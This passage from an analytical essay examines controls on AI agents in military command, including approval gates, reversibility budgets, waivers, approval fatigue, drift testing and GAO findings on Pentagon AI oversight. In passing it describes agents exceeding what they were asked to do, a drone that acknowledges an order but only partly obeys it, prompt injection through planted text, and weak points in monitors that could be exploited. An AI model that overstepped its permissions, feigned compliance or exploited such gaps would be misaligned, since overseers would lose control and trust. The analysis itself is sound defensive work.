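In the headquarters with the surveillance drones, the agent could turn a drone's camera freely and move the drone as long as it notified the duty officer, but it would need approval before sending the drone over a neutral country. A commander would tolerate that requirement more easily than having to approve every task, because it would rarely cause delays.

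But someone has to sort the actions by whether they can be undone, and the labels will sometimes be wrong. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility, gives the example of an agent that edits a private file. A saved copy makes the edit look reversible, but restoring the copy may erase work that a colleague has done since. *Parallax* (2026) notes that a system can only reverse what it controls, which excludes messages it has sent and changes on other organisations' computers. In war, a reversal can also come too late. An operator may switch a radar back on after four minutes, but a missile may have arrived while it was off.

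Removing permissions that the mission doesn't need avoids some of this sorting and causes no delay in battle. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent exercises whatever authority its tools allow, whether or not a commander meant to grant it. They imagine an agent with a tool for reassigning units. The agent could use it to move a maintenance unit between support areas, or to take away the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Removing the tool would prevent both, so a designer would do better to limit the tool to maintenance units.

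Narrow permissions are hard to maintain because missions change. An agent with no use for the fuel database on Monday may need it on Wednesday, after the enemy cuts a supply route. Staff who have to wait a day for access will ask for much broader access next time. A duty officer could instead grant access that expires automatically after a few hours. Agents with narrow permissions still need monitoring. Several software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying inside their permitted workspace.

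Commanders have a particularly strong reason to keep controls that also limit an enemy, like the coded locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe. An enemy who plants false instructions in text an agent reads, or captures the computer it runs on, can do less if the agent has few permissions. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes tagging each of an agent's beliefs with the sensor or report it came from. Staff who discover that a feed is false could then remove every belief that depended on it. A commander would want this tagging even if agents never misbehaved on their own.

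An enemy may also exploit a control. Sahoo warns of "denial-of-governance" attacks, in which an enemy makes a healthy agent appear out of control so that the agent's own side restricts it. He suggests keeping the thresholds for restriction secret, varying them within approved ranges, and including such attacks in tests. The tests seem clearly worthwhile, but if the thresholds vary, a commander who can't predict when an agent will stop may not want to depend on it.

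### Supervision in wartime conditions

If the link to headquarters may fail, someone near the agent should be able to supervise it. An officer on the same ship, or within range of a cable or a short-range radio, can approve a strike while the enemy jams everything else. If an agent loses even this contact and misses a scheduled check-in, Sahoo proposes limiting it to reversible actions until someone confirms its state. A surveillance drone could keep watching a road, but an attack drone couldn't attack, so jamming would still achieve part of what the enemy wanted.

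Local supervisors are often junior, may be exhausted, and may belong to the unit that needs the strike. A force could encourage them to be careful by copying each approval record to a device that the local unit can't alter, for an officer elsewhere to read later. This wouldn't stop a bad strike, but supervisors would know that someone outside the unit was going to review their approvals.

A force should also have enough reviewers for the number of requests it expects in war. A budget office may cut reviewers who are idle in peacetime, so they could hold other jobs and practise reviewing in exercises run at wartime volume. This works only if the war doesn't make their other jobs busier too. An instructor at a training school may be free to move when fighting starts, but a logistics planner almost certainly won't be.

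Finally, a force can agree in advance which controls an officer may relax, and for how long. Richard and colleagues mention a civilian model in the change plans that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for medical devices. A manufacturer gets approval for a limited range of future changes and can then make them without a new application. A military version might let a named officer relax part of an approval gate for three days if the number of requests passes a set threshold. Staff have time to consider what could go wrong when they write such a plan, which they won't have during an attack.

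But a plan of this kind may make controls easier to remove, because an officer who would otherwise have had to argue for relaxing them can invoke the plan instead. Careful drafting may not prevent mistakes, as Eisenhower's advance instructions on nuclear weapons showed.

Some experimental evidence also supports this worry. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who approved an agent's actions one at a time with people who wrote permission rules beforehand. Among the first 94 participants, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. Only 16 participants wrote rules, so the true gap could be about 10 to 40 points. Case-by-case approval wasn't reliable either, as people approved 40 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw. A military staff would have lawyers and weeks to prepare, so its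 rules should be better, but it would also have to anticipate a much less familiar situation.

Planning to relax a control probably makes sense only when the force expects that control to become overloaded, which mostly means approval gates. Without a plan, a commander facing a huge backlog may switch the gate off entirely. A plan to relax log-keeping or a fixed boundary is harder to justify, because neither slows the fighting much.

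### A waiver request for a cyber-defence agent

Suppose an agent defends a military network, and a team of officers must approve everything it does. The team can clear 120 requests an hour, but during a major attack the agent sends 500 an hour. After one hour the backlog is 380 requests, and a new request waits more than three hours. The officers ask their commander to suspend the approval requirement until the attack ends.

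The commander should refuse that request and offer a narrower alternative. On inspection, 95 per cent of the agent's actions seem easy to reverse, such as disconnecting a computer or blocking an outside address. If those are approved automatically, the team has 25 requests an hour left to review. By the queue formula, the average time to a decision is then 1 / (120 − 25) hours, or about 38 seconds, including 30 seconds for the review. The agent can defend the network at almost full speed but still needs the team's approval to wipe a disk.

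The team would now be idle for most of each hour. The commander could have the officers spend a minute on each request instead of 30 seconds, or have them also review the 60 or so automatic actions an hour whose labels look most doubtful. Either change would raise the average time to about 1 minute 43 seconds. The second is probably better, because doubtful labels are the arrangement's main weakness.

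If 2 per cent of the actions labelled reversible are actually irreversible, between 9 and 10 irreversible actions an hour go unreviewed, or 114 in a 12-hour shift. Even if all 25 actions gated each hour are irreversible, more than a quarter of the agent's irreversible actions escape the gate.

An action that looks reversible might still be hard to undo. Suppose an agent finds that an intruder has altered a supply server and restores the server from that morning's copy. This is on the list of reversible actions because the software saves the current version first. By the time an officer notices that the morning copy was missing several units' ammunition requests, other units have entered new ones. Going back to the saved version would erase the new requests, and keeping the restored version would lose the old ones. Someone may be able to combine the two by hand, but some of the ammunition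 will arrive late.

The agent could also do serious damage through a series of correctly labeled actions. Disconnecting one computer is easy to undo, but if the agent disconnects 300 in ten minutes, the headquarters stops working. An officer who sees one request at a time may miss this. One of the approval screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequences.

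Sahoo proposes an "irreversibility budget" for the same problem. Every action gets a score from 0 (anyone can fully undo it) to 1 (nobody can undo it). The software adds up the scores, and the agent must stop for permission when the total reaches a limit set by the commander. If each of the 475 automatic actions an hour scored 0.01, a limit of 5 would stop the agent after about 63 minutes. The budget catches small effects that add up, but it doesn't help with an action that someone has wrongly scored as 0.

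A waiver that takes account of these failures might have the following terms.

| Term | What the waiver requires |
|---|---|
| Scope | Actions on an attached list pass without approval. Everything else waits, including any action the list doesn't mention. |
| Cap | The agent needs approval to have more than 20 computers disconnected at once. |
| Owner | One named officer answers for the waiver. |
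| Expiry | 18:00 on 14 March, 72 hours after signature, when the software restores the full gate. Only the commander's superior can renew the waiver. |
| Log review | Every 12 hours, an analyst from outside the unit checks 150 automatic actions chosen at random. |
| Restoring the gate | The full gate returns early if requests stay below 100 an hour for six hours. If the analyst finds an action that nobody could undo, the gate returns at once for that type of action. |

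The analyst would check a random sample of 150 from the roughly 5,700 automatic actions in each 12-hour period, which would take five hours at two minutes each. If 2 per cent of the actions had wrong labels, the sample would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A sample with no errors wouldn't prove that the list was right, because if 1 per cent of the labels were wrong, the analyst would miss all 57 mislabelled actions more than a fifth of the time. The review comes too late to stop any of the actions it examines, so its main use is to correct the list before the next shift.

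The threshold of 100 requests an hour also comes from the queue formula. At that rate, with the full gate and a team that can clear 120 an hour, a request would get a decision in three minutes on average, a delay most of the agent's work could tolerate. A vaguer condition, such as "when the situation improves", would let the officers who find the gate annoying decide when to restore it.

If the attack is still going on when the waiver expires after 72 hours, the software will restore the full gate and the backlog will start again. The owner should therefore have to request a renewal or more reviewers at least 12 hours before then. Five teams of the same size, sharing one queue, could handle all 500 requests in under a minute each on average. If the attack looks likely to last for months, finding those teams may be better than renewing the waiver 30 times.

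### Controls that lapse without a decision

Many controls stop working without anyone deciding to waive them, because the people who operate them gradually stop paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Because these reports cover only failures, they can't show how often review works, but they show two common ways it fails.

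Software can make the lapse permanent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" buttons reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* advises designers to consider automatic approval for any type of action that users always approve. That is reasonable if users are checking what they approve, but *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A military system that learned from its officers' approvals could keep allowing a type of action because exhausted officers approved it during one night shift.

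Richard and colleagues describe how this might happen in a headquarters where an agent constantly proposes new tasks for units. The more the agent proposes, the less time officers have to check each proposal, and they have the least time when the fighting is heaviest. Approval rates rise both when the agent improves and when approval becomes routine, so a commander who sees a 99 per cent approval rate can't tell which has happened. The paper recommends counting the proposals that officers reject and recording their reasons.

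An inspector could look for four signs, but each has a possible innocent explanation.

| Sign | How to measure it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals too quick for thought | Time from opening a request to deciding, compared with the time a trained officer needs to read it | The requests are simple or nearly identical |
| Almost no refusals | Refusals per thousand requests, with the reasons | The agent seldom asks for anything wrong |
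| Renewed waivers | Number of renewals, and whether the original reason still applies | The emergency is still going on |
| Unread logs | When someone last opened them, and what changed as a result | Analysts use automated summaries and open the full log only after a warning |

Test requests can help explain a low refusal rate. A separate team could occasionally insert a request that any attentive officer should refuse, with the software set so that approving it has no effect. If officers refuse only 1 real request in 1,000 but 19 of 20 test requests, they are evidently reading the requests, and the agent is behaving well. If they approve most of the test requests, the gate no longer works, even if the rules still require it. Anthropic's test with hired software testers worked similarly. A military could run such tests in peacetime to learn how many requests an officer can handle before the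 results get worse, and set shift lengths accordingly.

The inspector should come from outside the unit. A commander who finds that a gate has lapsed has little incentive to report it, because restoring it would slow the unit down. McNamara learned of the all-zero launch codes from Blair, not from the Strategic Air Command.

### Two proposals for testing and measuring control

Even if officers keep paying attention, the agent may change. Militaries normally test a system, approve that version, and test again when someone modifies it. Richard and colleagues argue that agents undermine this method. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. One is that test results stay valid until someone declares a change. But an agent that remembers earlier missions can behave differently in October than it did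 in May, even though nobody has changed the software.

One example is an agent that tracks ships for a naval task group. At a change of watch, the agent passes on its own guesses along with what the sensors observed, and the new officer can't tell them apart. The agent's version number hasn't changed, so the rules don't require a new test. A monitor's test results can go out of date in the same way.

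The paper recommends trying to establish narrow claims about a system rather than the broad claim that it is safe. Testers might show that an agent is reliable in one role under stated conditions, or that a fixed rule checks certain dangerous actions before they happen. They could also run the agent many times on the same task to measure how much its behaviour varies, so that they can recognise an unusual change later.

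After the agent enters service, the force could keep a frozen copy of the version it approved. Testers would periodically give both versions the same live inputs to check whether the agent in service had drifted. A large enough change would require a new approval, even if nobody had updated the agent. Adding an agent to a team should also lead the force to reconsider its approval. The paper cites an experiment in which attackers got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, but less than 3 per cent of the time from either model alone. If testers can't produce evidence on some point, the force should write down what it doesn't know, name someone responsible, and state when the permission to use the agent will expire.

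These proposals are sensible, but Richard and colleagues did not test them empirically. Much of what they recommend comes from medicine, aviation and other civilian fields, and they say nobody has validated it for military command. They worked from public documents and about a dozen interviews, so classified programmes may already follow some of their recommendations. They also leave aside how to show that a person can supervise an agent effectively, which they call the largest remaining gap. An approval gate depends on effective supervision, so their methods could establish a great deal about the agent without showing whether the gate works.

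Sahoo's paper deals with the period after deployment. He wants to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a human is in control with a score that changes during a mission. Six measures go into it:

- whether the agent understands orders as the operator meant them
- whether corrections change what it does
- how far its beliefs differ from the operator's
- how much of its irreversibility budget is left
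- how recently someone checked its state
- what share of a group of agents still responds properly

Each of the six scores runs from 0 to 1, and the overall score is the lowest of them, so a good result on one can't offset a bad result on another. The overall score determines how much the agent may do.

| Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Continue normally |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Continue, with more frequent checks |
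| 0.4 to 0.6 | Take only reversible actions |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Protect itself and hold position; anything else needs explicit approval |
| Below 0.2 | Go to a safe state, such as returning to base |

Software outside the agent enforces the restrictions, so the agent can't get around them by arguing. Sahoo illustrates the system with eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing. At minute 23, the enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the target. One acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score drops to 0.58, and the system limits all eight drones to reversible actions. The commander then resets the noncompliant drone's beliefs about the target, and by minute 45 the score has risen to 0.86.

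A graduated system like this could appeal to commanders, because they would lose some of an agent's abilities instead of the whole agent. But a trial would probably expose a problem with the formula. One of the six measures is the unused share of the irreversibility budget. Once an agent has used more than 40 per cent of its budget, that measure falls below 0.6 and limits the agent to reversible actions, even if the other five measures are perfect. A commander who allowed a budget of 5 would effectively get 2. In the cyber-defence example, the agent's normal work would trigger restrictions after about 25 minutes. A different threshold for that one measure would fix this, but a commander who met the problem in battle might switch the scoring off.

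The drone mission is invented, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration against real agents. Nobody has yet evaluated how much work the system would create for operators. They would have to watch a dashboard, respond to alerts and state their own confidence in key judgements so that the software can compare it with the agent's. A headquarters that is already short of reviewers might not use the system if it adds too much work.

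### GAO's review of Pentagon oversight

All of these checks need people to carry them out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon implements Responsible AI, its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included AI agents and automatic target recognition software.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven of 10 respondents said someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know whether anyone would. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations, and four had not. Nine of the 10 organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards specific oversight activities. Four respondents said their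 project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's Responsible AI tenets.

A "don't know" doesn't rule out continued monitoring, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But if an official chosen to answer for a project can't say whether monitoring will continue, the project may well not have budgeted for it. The seven positive answers aren't entirely reassuring either, because monitoring a system's outputs could mean checking whether it labels tanks correctly, which would reveal little about what an agent did with its permissions.

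GAO says the results can't be generalised. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth's January memo and Agent Network, so it can't show whether the push for speed has weakened monitoring. It does show that some projects had gaps before that push began.

The rest of the review concerns the people meant to help projects like these. The department authorised 10 posts for its Responsible AI Division in 2023. By February 2026 only three were filled, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring. A 2022 plan set out 64 efforts, such as developing tools and training, and 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. Finishing them wouldn't in itself put a control on any agent. However, Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that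 the Marine Corps told GAO it had no Responsible AI tools in its classified environment, which is where the most dangerous agents are likely to run.

GAO also found a case of oversight lapsing without anyone deciding to end it. A council that coordinates Responsible AI work across the department stopped meeting in late 2024 and didn't meet again until August 2025. Officials told GAO that they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI, Military Times reports. During the gap, four parts of the department ran into problems that the council might have helped with. The council still has no charter setting how often it must meet, and GAO warns that it is "at risk of lapsing again".

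In August 2025 the department had the AI office that contains the division report to the under secretary for research and engineering. Emil Michael, who holds that post and runs the Barrier Removal Board, is therefore responsible for the staff who promote testing and monitoring. He could use both roles to make checks faster without weakening them, but if he weakened them, the staff would find it hard to object.

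GAO recommended creating a charter for the council and addressing the staffing shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations, but KJZZ reports that the department had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published them.

The Pentagon's independent weapons testing office has lost many more staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and projected savings of $300 million a year. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* describes a separate June 2026 GAO report on what followed. The office was back up to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly for ordinary reasons such as cancelled projects and completed tests. Even so, each civilian post now covers nearly four programmes instead of about two.

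The office did add staff to a new cyber unit, which could help with agents that work inside networks. GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented flaws, but no confirmed case of this happening. Congress had asked the office for a report on how the cuts had affected its testing, due within 60 days of a 2026 spending law. By May, the office hadn't submitted it.
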